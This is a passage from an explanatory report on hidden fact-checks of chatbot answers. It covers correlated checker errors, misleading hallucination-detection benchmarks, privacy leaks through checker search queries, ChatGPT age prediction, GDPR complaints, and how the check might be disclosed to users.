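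P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each checker accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do.

The company could replace one checker with a model from a different family, or with a more accurate one. In tests of 15 open models using one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both checkers accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one checker's error rate reduces it to 6.3%. The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller, with the share falling from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe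 the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' written verdicts and found that up to 37% of the claims two models both accepted were false. The test paired each true claim with a false opposite, so this share would be much lower in a draft with few fabrications.

The checker can also use these pairs to find some shared errors without knowing the truth, for example by asking two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. Depending on the data, this test revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

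Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine frontier models from seven families judged the relation between pairs of texts, much as an entailment judge does. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. Cleverer ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the loss from their shared errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote doesn't show which one. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) also found that groups of detectors failed to beat the best single detector on real conversations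 with users.

Other papers are more favourable to mixed groups of models. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) argues that when one model keeps repeating the same invented fact, models with different training data can outvote it, while repeatedly sampling that model alone would miss the error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the reduction was often less than one or two per 100 questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered.

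The strongest counterexample is *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), in which seven models judged whether a supplied legal text supported a claim. At least three models were wrong on 8.5% of the claims, but all seven were wrong on only 0.24%. A majority vote fails only when at least four models are wrong, so it would have been right on at least 91.5% of the claims. The supplied text may have helped the models avoid shared errors, but a text alone doesn't prevent them, because Kohli's judges also had the relevant text and still made them.

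### A different model or different evidence

A checker may avoid shared errors better by using different evidence than by using a different model. If two models learned the same false story about a trial, they may both approve it from memory. A program that looks up the trial's registration number doesn't depend on what either model learned. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that better reliability has to come from better models or from grounding, not from consensus. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) recommends combining methods that fail in different ways, since signals inside a model tend to miss the model's confident errors.

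None of these studies tests the reply directly. The medical experiment comes closest, and its results are mixed. Masimov and colleagues gave the same checker smaller extracts from the right section of the right guideline. Precision rose from 45% to 51%, and the checker caught 47 of the 59 known errors instead of 42. With the same evidence and GPT-5.4 as a second judge, acting only on flags from both models would have raised precision from 47% to 61% but lost 50 of the 284 correct flags. Here, adding a better model reduced false alarms more than better extracts did.

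Running the same checker more than once also caught more errors. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Many of the misses were therefore due to chance, not to errors the checker consistently overlooks. But combining runs also combines their false alarms. The 59 also include only errors that at least one run had flagged, so the true recall may be lower.

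These comparisons all start from the right set of guidelines. If the checker has no relevant source, as with the Oslo trial before a search, even a stronger model can only guess from memory, so different evidence probably matters most. But the checker also has to use the evidence it receives. *When Citations Mislead?* found that models often relied on the law they had already learned instead of the supplied text, and accepted claims that were true of the law but missing from the document.

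### Scores that flattered the detectors

Several popular tests have made detectors look better than they are. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that four of six common test sets put both the right answer and the wrong one into the text that the model reads, so a detector can succeed by using differences in wording. On one of these sets, HaluEval, a simple comparison of the words reached an AUC of 0.98 without looking inside the model.

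Hussain and Kantarcioglu then compared 22 detection methods on the two sets where models had answered freely. On HaluBench, two probes trained on labelled errors scored about 0.91, while methods that learned without labels did little better than guessing. On RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

The RAGTruth result is surprising, because *Grounding Probes* reported 0.894 on the same collection. The difference may arise because Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 answers, and because their own probe averages the activations over the whole answer, which could hide the signal from a short invention. Their result shows that these probes fail in that set-up, but other probes may still work on RAGTruth. The 0.91 on HaluBench is also somewhat uncertain, since an automated judge supplied the labels. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*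 (2025) cites work in which the accuracy of SAPLMA, one of the two successful probes, fell to chance when researchers negated the test sentences.

Artificial errors can also make a check look more accurate than it is. Researchers built the HaluEval benchmark by telling a model to hallucinate, and errors made this way tend to stand out. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 score of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on errors that models had made naturally. None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they reviewed met all seven of their criteria, which included natural errors, human labels and long documents. On their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, simply asking a language model for a verdict was competitive with more specialised methods.

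The answer key can be wrong as well. Many researchers have used ROUGE, a measure of shared words, to decide whether an answer is correct, so a correct answer in different words can count as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) rescored several detectors with a language model as the judge. In the worst case, perplexity's AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure is relative to the lower score, and the drop from the original score is 31%.

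Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.836 to 0.729 in the same test but hardly changed on average for another model. Simple measures of answer length sometimes did as well as complex detectors. One likely reason is that ROUGE tends to mark long answers wrong, because they share a smaller proportion of their words with a short reference answer. The replacement judge also made mistakes. On 200 answers, many chosen because the two scoring methods disagreed, 74% of the answers it marked as hallucinations really were, compared with 40% for ROUGE.

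Scores from different benchmarks often can't be compared. If a detector underlines "52 minutes" and a human annotator underlined "slept 52 minutes longer", one scoring rule may count a success and another a failure. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows a case where the same output scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, names or sentences. People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. When the paper compared one annotator's marks with the majority view of the others, the F1 score was 0.29 for exact matches and 0.65 for overlapping characters.

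This table collects results on errors that models made naturally. An F1 score of 66% and an AUC of 0.91 measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

| Material | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with users | Groups of language models | F1 close to or above 60% |
| Answers based on documents | Trained detector | F1 of 66% to 69% |
| HaluBench questions | Trained probes | AUC of about 0.91 |
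| Answers about heart disease | GPT-4.1-mini with guidelines | Precision of 45% to 51%, recall of 36% to 41% in one run |
| Scientific peer reviews | Claude Opus 4.7 | Recall of 85%, false positive rate of 0.3% |

Newer models would probably improve on some of these results, but a company still needs to test a checker on its own chatbot's answers. The test needs enough errors the chatbot made on its own to measure recall, and enough correct claims to measure a low false positive rate.

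### Languages, obscure people and recent events

An average error rate can hide large differences between subjects and users. Differences between languages are the least studied. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested detectors only in English, and Belikova and Rykov used the English part of a multilingual collection. Results are probably worse in languages with less text online, because a model sees each fact fewer times and a search has fewer pages to find. The best model in the Colombian test answered 90.5% of questions correctly, which suggests that models can still do well outside the best-covered legal systems, but the test didn't cover hidden checks.

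Chatbots and checkers both make more mistakes about obscure people. A model rarely gets Einstein's birthday wrong, but its training data may include a lesser-known person's birthday only once, in an obituary. GPT-4's accuracy in the WikiChat tests fell to 56% on obscure topics. The web also contains less evidence about obscure people, so a strict checker removes more true statements about them.

In this example, a checker flags every claim for which its search finds no support, and the search is assumed never to find support for an invented claim. The figures below are hypothetical and describe one 20-claim biography of each person.

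| Subject | Claims invented | True claims the search supports | Inventions flagged | True claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film star | 1 of 20 | 95% | 1 | About 1 | 51% |
| Local councillor | 8 of 20 | 60% | 8 | About 5 | 63% |

The checker deletes 40% of the true statements about the councillor and only 5% of those about the film star, even though its precision is higher for the councillor. A company should measure the false positive rate for each kind of subject as well as precision, because precision alone would suggest that the check works better for obscure people.

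Errors also arise when facts have changed recently. A model trained before a medical guideline changed may write the old rule, and a second model trained before the change may approve it. Outdated knowledge may explain the 37 flagged claims in the medical experiment that followed a different version of the guidelines. Search helps only if it returns the current version. If the checker's documents predate the change, the checker may reject the correct new rule and restore the old one. Storing a date with each piece of evidence would let the checker detect that a claim and its source might come from different versions.

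Detectors also work less well for people who don't fit a pattern. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained small models on synthetic data in which one feature often occurred with another. When the link was strong, most detection methods, including perplexity and probes, lost much of their precision. A model that has learned such a link may be as confident about the exceptions as about everyone else, so a probe might find no sign of uncertainty when a chatbot wrongly tells a user "As a mother".

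## What the checker sees, sends and keeps

To tell whether a phrase like "As a mother" makes a false assumption, a checker has to read what the user has said about their life. It may also send parts of the conversation to other companies and store its verdict. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that an AI agent can leak personal data through its search queries, intermediate results, stored memory and messages to other agents, as well as through its final answer. A hidden check can leak data in most of the same ways.

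| Step | What it handles in the night-shift example | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the conversation | "I'm a nurse on night shifts" | The chatbot company |
| Read stored memories | Old chats, emails or photos | The chatbot company |
| Search for evidence | "night-shift nurses dark glasses sleep trial Oslo 2021" | A search company and any websites the checker opens |
| Call an outside verifier | The draft and perhaps the record of stated facts | The company that sells the check |
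| Log the verdict | "User is a mother: unsupported, 0.90" | Staff, auditors and anyone who steals the log |

The second row can cover many kinds of data. Gizmodo's *Google Gemini's 'Personal Intelligence' Pulls from Your Search and YouTube History* lists emails, photos, files, maps, flights and hotels among the sources Gemini can use with permission. In one of Google's examples, Gemini found the number plate of a family's van in a photo. A checker would have to open the same photo to verify the answer.

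Some of this material remains after the conversation ends. Venkatachary explains that Google doesn't train Gemini directly on a user's inbox or photo library, but does train it on prompts, responses and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to produce those responses. If a company also trained on its checker's verdicts, a guess that the checker had deleted could still end up in the training data.

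### What search queries reveal

The query about the Oslo trial contains no name, and a journalist or a researcher could have sent it. But the same user might ask two more questions that evening, and the checker might search for a claim from each answer.

| Claim in the draft | Search query | What the query suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A 2021 trial in Oslo tested dark glasses on nurses | night-shift nurses dark glasses sleep trial Oslo 2021 | An interest in nurses who work nights |
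| Melatonin is safe with lamotrigine | melatonin lamotrigine interaction | Someone takes a drug for epilepsy or bipolar disorder |
| The first bus from City Hospital leaves at 7:10 | City Hospital first bus weekday morning | Someone leaves that hospital early in the morning |

Together, the queries point to a night nurse at City Hospital who has epilepsy or bipolar disorder, and a colleague might be able to identify the nurse from that description. If the chatbot company sends all its users' searches from its own servers, the search company may not know which queries belong together. Queries that arrive seconds apart or share a session number would be easier to link.

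This build-up of harmless pieces is called the mosaic effect. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured it in agents that answer questions using private company documents and web pages. A second model saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to work out what the private documents contained. In one example, an agent searched twice for the growth in a company's online traffic, then used the figure 15% in a search on another subject. An observer could conclude that the traffic had grown by 15%.

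The observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks when the agent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. Warning the agent about leaks reduced this to 25.5%, mainly because the agent searched less. Training it only to answer more questions correctly raised leakage to 51.8%, partly because it searched more. A company that tunes a checker purely for accuracy could increase leakage in the same way.

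Gurung and colleagues then retrained the agent with a penalty for queries that revealed private facts. Leakage fell to 6.5%, while the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. The retrained agent still made specific searches, but it named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%. On a sample of 100 tasks, a stronger observer, Claude Opus 4.7, found 14.3% leakage from the retrained agent, about twice the 7.3% found by the original observer. These rates are probably higher than a hidden check would produce, because the researchers designed the tasks so that private facts would feed into later searches, and the observer saw every query. The study also tested leakage of a company's secrets rather than a person's.

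Even when queries are encrypted, an internet provider can see which addresses an agent contacts and when. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, used only this information to recover, by their measure, over 73% of the functional and subject content of users' prompts, and up to 19 of 32 personal traits over several sessions. The agents visited 70 to 140 domains, so a checker that reads a few search results would expose much less. But the type of tool can still reveal something about the user. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a doctor whose occupation an observer could infer from the traffic pattern of a diagnosis tool.

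Websites could also learn about the user from the pages a checker visits. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) explains that an agent chooses pages based on the user's query, past conversations and stored memory, so its choices can reflect interests built up over many chats. A checker would have the same problem if it could see the user's whole history when planning its searches, but not if it saw only the claim.

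### Whether a better check needs more data

A checker would probably judge assumptions better with more information about the user. For example, if it could read the nurse's inbox, it might find school newsletters and infer that the nurse is a parent.

But the checker has to decide whether the draft had evidence behind it. If the model that wrote the draft never saw the newsletters, "As a mother" was a guess, whatever the inbox contains. To catch guesses like this, the checker needs only what the writing model had. Searching the inbox would make the result worse, because the checker would approve a lucky guess and see more of the nurse's life.

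Extra data does help when the writing model has misread something real. The model may take the receipt for heavy metal tickets as evidence of the user's taste, while the checker can see from an email wishing a brother a happy birthday that the tickets were probably a gift. Extra data can also show that the user returned a book or cancelled a booking. In these cases accuracy conflicts with privacy, although the chatbot could often avoid the conflict by asking the user or leaving the detail out.

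The check can also create sensitive data. Suppose the nurse mentions being tired, and the draft replies that tiredness is normal in the second trimester. The nurse has said nothing about pregnancy, so the checker deletes the sentence and logs "User is pregnant: unsupported". The nurse never sees the guess, but the company now has a record linking their account to a pregnancy. Someone counting keywords in the log could easily miss the word "unsupported" and count the nurse as pregnant. A probe that reads the model's internal guess about the user's gender can create a similar record for every user, including those whose answers never mention gender.

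Deleting a sentence may not remove every trace of the information the model was given, either. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), a model does a routine task with some of a user's stored memories in its context, and an attacker tries to tell from the output whether a particular memory, such as a pregnancy, was among them. The paper counts a memory's influence on an unrelated answer as a leak, even if the attacker can't read the memory's contents. This is a reason not to give the whole record to the model that rewrites a failed sentence.

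### Designs that expose less

The simplest restriction is to check claims about the user only against the current conversation. This works for the nurse, whose message contains all the relevant facts. It fails when a chatbot correctly remembers something from last month, because the checker would flag a true and well-supported statement. How much this reduces accuracy depends on the quality of the memory. Memory systems also store many false or outdated facts, so ignoring memory would block some errors. A compromise is to give the checker only the memory that the draft used, in the user's own words.

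Running the checker on the user's own device keeps the conversation away from outside verifiers, and small models can do the checking. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B both to split text into claims and to judge them against Wikipedia articles, and repeats the process with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy drops mostly because the evidence is limited, as it did with FActScore, which rejected true claims because it checked only one Wikipedia page. A local copy of Wikipedia would probably not mention the Oslo trial even if it were real. If the local checker searches the web instead, the user's internet provider can watch the traffic, as in Jeong and colleagues' attack.

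Removing names from queries hurts performance less. When Gurung and colleagues stripped every name from the retrained agent's searches, leakage fell from 6.5% to 1.1% and the share of tasks it completed fell from 58.1% to 52.6%. But a name filter might leave in "nurse", "night shift" and "lamotrigine", because they aren't names of people or places. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling* (2026) cites evidence that language models can infer personal traits from text that seems harmless, and concludes that removing names is no longer enough.

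A checker could remove other personal details or replace them with invented ones. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, compared the two methods on 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, using a separate model to score the answers. In practical tasks, removing health details barely changed the average score (+0.19), while removing relationship details lowered it by 14.25 points. Replacing health details with invented ones scored 14.04 points lower than removing them, because the model treated the invented details as facts and solved the wrong problem. When users wanted sympathy, replacement did slightly better than removal.

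For a fact-check, removal is clearly the safer choice. If the checker changed "nurses" to "teachers" in its query, it would search for a trial that the draft never mentioned. Searching for "shift workers" would reveal less and could still find the trial, though there would be more results to sort through. *Need to Know* (2026) grades such rewritten queries on whether they leak something sensitive, lose a detail the task needs, or add a sensitive detail that the user never gave. The third test is useful here because a model that rewrites the nurse's query could add "mother" again.

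A small model on the user's device could do this rewriting, but not perfectly. Liu, Xie and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters that found 72.7% of the sensitive statements in prompts, up from 52.4% before training. Even in its privacy-first mode, the rewritten prompts contained 40.5% of the sensitive statements.

The checker can also search less often. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a system that skips the search when a model is certain and consistent about a claim. This sends fewer queries outside the system, but leaves errors unchecked when the model repeats them confidently. A company could skip searches only when the query would involve health or another sensitive subject, and soften the claim if the model is at all uncertain.

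Deleting the checker's verdicts as soon as an answer appears doesn't affect that answer's accuracy, but it prevents the company from later measuring how often the checker was wrong. It also leaves a user who suspects a bad edit with no record to cite. The company could keep only totals, such as the number of claims about family life that failed each day. These would show a sudden change, but not whether the flags were right. The company needs some full examples to check that, which it could collect from volunteers and delete after a fixed period.

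### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already runs a system that guesses a user's age in the background and acts on the result. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they have given. The system may also look at the general topics a person discusses, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has automatically moved accounts it estimates belong to someone under 18 to a version with stricter limits on violent, sexual and other sensitive content, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

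OpenAI's age prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. In a check of assumptions about the user, the user's own statement should normally take precedence. OpenAI reverses this rule because some teenagers lie about their age, and it chooses the more restricted version when it is unsure. This is reasonable if missing a child does more harm than restricting an adult, but it makes OpenAI more likely to restrict adults by mistake.

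The system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. In *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the prediction isn't perfect but gives no error rates. If 100 of 1,000 users were minors, and the system missed 12% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of adults, it would restrict 88 minors and 45 adults. About a third of the restricted accounts would then belong to adults.

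A test in autumn 2026 found more serious misses. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with remarks about 13-year-olds, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. A week may be too short for a system that relies on long-term patterns, but it is harder to explain why the testers' plain statements had no effect when the chatbot's replies reflected them.

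Adults who want to contest the guess can see their account's age category in the settings and, where the option is available, verify their age through a company called Persona. Verification requires a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the document. OpenAI stops predicting the person's age after verification. Users can also object by email.

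To correct a guess based on topics and hours of use, the user therefore has to show their face or a passport. TechRadar reports that sharing this information bothers some adults more than the extra step does. The nurse would have a milder version of the same problem, because they could correct "As a mother" only by telling the chatbot whether they have children.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information that relates to an identifiable person. It requires companies to collect no more of this information than they need, to keep it accurate and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected.

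The EU's Court of Justice has moved towards treating inferences as personal data too. In 2014, it ruled that the facts about an applicant in an immigration file were personal data but the legal analysis was not. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments can relate to a person just as facts can. On that reasoning, the note "User is a mother: unsupported" is probably personal data if the company stores it under the user's account.

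Stricter rules apply to sensitive guesses. The GDPR generally forbids companies from processing data about health, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters without explicit consent or another specific exemption. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that this ban applies whether or not the information is correct. So if a log links the nurse to a pregnancy, the company couldn't defend it by saying the guess was wrong.

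The right to correction is less suited to such a log. European regulators' 2017 guidelines on profiling discuss a patient whom a computer places in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if the patient never falls ill, because it gave only a probability, though the patient may add a statement to the record. Similarly, "the draft assumed that the user is a mother" accurately describes the draft even if the user has no children. The right to deletion would be more useful to the nurse. Deleting verdicts immediately protects the nurse's privacy, but a request for access will then return nothing, leaving no way to learn what the system had guessed.

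### The noyb complaints

Chatbots also invent claims about people who aren't using them, and the Austrian privacy group noyb has tested how the duty of accuracy applies to these claims. The privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024) reported that in April 2024 noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT had given the wrong birthday for the group's founder. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

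In the second, far more serious case, a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with Norway's regulator, citing the duty of accuracy in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR. An article reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes noyb's argument that a small disclaimer about possible mistakes isn't enough, and gives the maximum penalty as 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

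By then, ChatGPT had gained web search and no longer called Holmen a murderer. But noyb argued that the false information remained in the system (Dawn, 2025). The earlier complaint was still unresolved, and Austria's regulator had passed it to Ireland's.

This argument matters for hidden checks because a check, like the fix OpenAI offered in the birthday case, stops a false statement from appearing but leaves the model unchanged. If noyb is right, a company could run an excellent checker and still break the law. Regulators have taken different positions on whether language models store personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they store none, which would make a filter on their answers a more adequate remedy. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that this has to be decided model by model.

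A checker might have caught the story about Holmen, since a search would have found no such trial. But the checker would have had to send his name to a search company together with the word "murder". A local search of court or news archives would avoid this. Otherwise, the checker could search for the name alone and look for the accusation in the results.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people more control over the data they provide than over the conclusions companies draw from it. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or could damage a reputation, is hard to verify, and is used in important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference,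 why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

The phrase "as a mother" in advice about sleep would probably not qualify, because no important decision depends on it. Age prediction comes closer, because it changes what a person can do with their account. OpenAI would have to explain why the hours when someone uses ChatGPT are a fair basis for judging their age, and show how often the system is wrong about adults as well as children.

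One objection is that the law already does much of this. The *Nowak* and Meta rulings bring many inferences within the GDPR. In February 2025 the Court of Justice also held that a woman refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. But that ruling covers only automated decisions with serious effects, and a company can explain an inference clearly without having a good reason for it.

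Other objections concern the burden of such a right. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned in 2018 that if almost all information counts as personal data, the law will become too broad to enforce. Duties for every risky inference would add to that burden. Companies may also resist revealing methods they regard as trade secrets, an obstacle Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves discuss.

Proving that an inference is reliable also takes data. To measure errors in age prediction, OpenAI needs the real ages of a sample of users. To measure errors in guesses about motherhood, a company would have to ask people about their children, though a sample of volunteers would be enough. The company could also avoid asking by not making the guess, and in the nurse's case the advice would be no worse without it.

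## Whether users should be told about the check

In the night-shift example, the nurse reads "Since you work nights" and never learns that the draft began "As a mother". The company could tell the nurse about the change in more or less detail.

| What the company discloses | What the nurse might read |
|---|---|
| That a check exists | "We check answers before you see them." |
| What it looks for | "We look for invented facts and for guesses about you." |
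| Its verdict on this answer | "We removed two claims because we found no support for them." |
| The wording it replaced | "The draft began 'As a mother' and cited a 2021 trial in Oslo." |

### The existence of the check and its rules

One danger of announcing a check is that people may take it as a guarantee. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Announcing that the company checks its chatbot's answers would encourage the same assumption.

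The hypothetical chatbot that writes 20 claims per answer and invents 5% of them shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose a checker with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate deletes every claim it flags. Only about 1.7% of the remaining claims are invented, but about a quarter of the answers still contain at least one invented claim if errors are independent.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) came closest to testing such an announcement. They showed some participants an explanation of AI search in which Google claims that web results reduce hallucinations. The explanation didn't change trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. Disclosing the use of AI can also lower trust, as it did in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Those participants learned that AI was involved,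 not that a safeguard existed, so the result may not apply to announcing a check.

Publishing the check's error rate would address misplaced trust better than hiding the check would. A user who doesn't know about the check can't object to it. If the check keeps deleting true statements about a local councillor, the user will probably conclude that the chatbot has little information about them.

Companies also have a reason to keep the rules secret, because people could exploit them. A publisher who knew that a checker accepted any web page as evidence could post a false claim online and wait for chatbots to repeat it. But ordinary users gain little by defeating a check that protects them, unlike a teenager trying to get past age prediction. A company can say that it looks for invented facts and guesses about the user without publishing its thresholds or its list of trusted websites.

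### The verdict and the original wording

Showing the verdict on each claim would also show users the checker's mistakes. At the same hypothetical error rates, the average answer would carry 2.6 warnings, most of them on sound claims. Users would have to look past the false alarms, and some would believe them. Wording the warning as "We found no source for this" instead of "This is false" helps a little, because the first can be accurate even when the claim is true.

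The case for showing users the verdict is that they may know better than the checker. A cardiologist who sees that the system has changed a dose can look up the correct one. If the answer shows only the new dose, even an expert may not notice the change.

The original wording is the most awkward part to show the user. A notice that quotes "As a mother" to the nurse repeats the guess that the check removed. If the draft had assumed the nurse was pregnant, the notice could embarrass them in front of anyone who could see the screen. The company would also have to store the deleted guess until it was shown.

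But users who can't see the original answer can't tell whether a rewrite removed an error or introduced one, as some rewrites did in the experiment on heart disease questions. They also can't tell whether a company is using the check to steer them, for example by deleting accurate criticism of its products.

A reasonable compromise is to treat the two kinds of fault differently. When the check changes a claim about the world, the chatbot could include a button that shows the earlier wording. When the check removes a guess about the user, the chatbot could say only that it removed an unsupported assumption, and show the wording if the user asks.

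### Google's double-check button

Google tried a visible check in Bard, since renamed Gemini. Pinsky (2023), in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*, announced a button that searched the web for evidence about an answer already on the screen. Bard then highlighted the sentences it could evaluate. Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* describes a test in which Bard's answer included the claim that Radiohead had won nine Brit Awards. The check turned the sentence brown because the search had found contradictory information. Users could see the verdict alongside the original wording, but only after pressing the button.

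Platformer's reporter asked why Google didn't check every Bard answer before showing it. Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director, replied that checking is often unnecessary because people also use Bard for things like poems and emails. Raicu objected in *Certainly, Here is a Blog Post* that these uses don't make checking less important for other requests. Her objection is stronger now that a classifier such as HaluGate's can sort requests quickly and cheaply, so a company could skip the poems and still check the medical advice. Krawczyk's reported reply didn't mention cost or delay, which would be better reasons for waiting to check until the user asks.

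The colours were also harder to interpret than they looked. Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, an older help page, gives these meanings:

| Highlight | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Search found content that is probably similar |
| Orange | Search found content that is probably different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There wasn't enough information, or the sentence wasn't meant as a factual claim |

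Orange therefore covered both claims that sources contradict, like the one about the Brit Awards, and claims that no source mentions, like the one about the Oslo trial. Google told Semafor, in *Google soups up Gmail and other apps with Bard AI updates*, that an orange sentence might or might not be true. A green link was not necessarily the source that Gemini had used. The button also didn't work on answers that used extensions, which connected the chatbot to services such as Gmail, so users couldn't check many of the answers that drew on their personal data.

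Google may have dropped the feature. Its current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes only a button that lists sources, though Google does not appear to have announced a removal.

### Answers that are easy to verify

A chatbot could instead write answers that users can check. *Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, a proposal on an online forum, would have the chatbot find a primary source and answer with an exact quotation from it and the author's name. The user could expand the quotation to see the full document. A small, fast model would check that the quotation was accurate. The chatbot would label its own inferences separately.

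This design would have kept the chatbot from citing the Oslo trial, because it would have had nothing to quote. It also suits claims about the user, because the chatbot can quote the user's messages. A reply that began "You said you work nights" would show the nurse what the advice depended on. The chatbot couldn't write "You said you're a mother" without inventing a quotation. The supposed Gemini instructions discourage this kind of phrasing.

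Readers of the proposal raised two main objections. The first was that quotations work only when someone has already stated the fact clearly, but people mostly want chatbots to explain, summarise or combine information. The proposal's author accepts this and suggests that the chatbot write its explanation from the sources, then check each claim against them. The second concerned copyright. One commenter reported that Claude's instructions on its website limited quotations to fewer than 15 words, which is often too short to show the context.

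Google uses a similar idea for personal data. PPC Land's *Google's AI now shows which of your apps it reads* reports that in January 2026, its AI Mode search tool displayed icons for Gmail, Photos, YouTube or Search beside text that drew on them. Users could tap an icon to see the email or photo. If Gemini recommended a heavy metal concert, tapping the icon would open the receipt for the brother's tickets and make the mistake easy to spot.

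### What people do with warnings

Marks on doubtful sentences can help people who have a reason to look closely. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents. For each set of questions, they saw an AI answer that sometimes contained planted errors, and they could open the documents to check it. Everyone used all four of the study's displays, which produced 2,880 quiz answers.

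| Display | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---|
| No marks | 78.1% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| One colour for contradicted sentences, another for unsupported ones | 87.5% |
| Two colours and a short explanation | 86.9% |

All three marked displays clearly beat the unmarked one, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, even though the explanations brought no measurable gain. They opened the documents about 9 times per 20 answers when given explanations, compared with 12 when given two colours alone. Some may have read the explanation instead of the source, although the evidence for this is weak.

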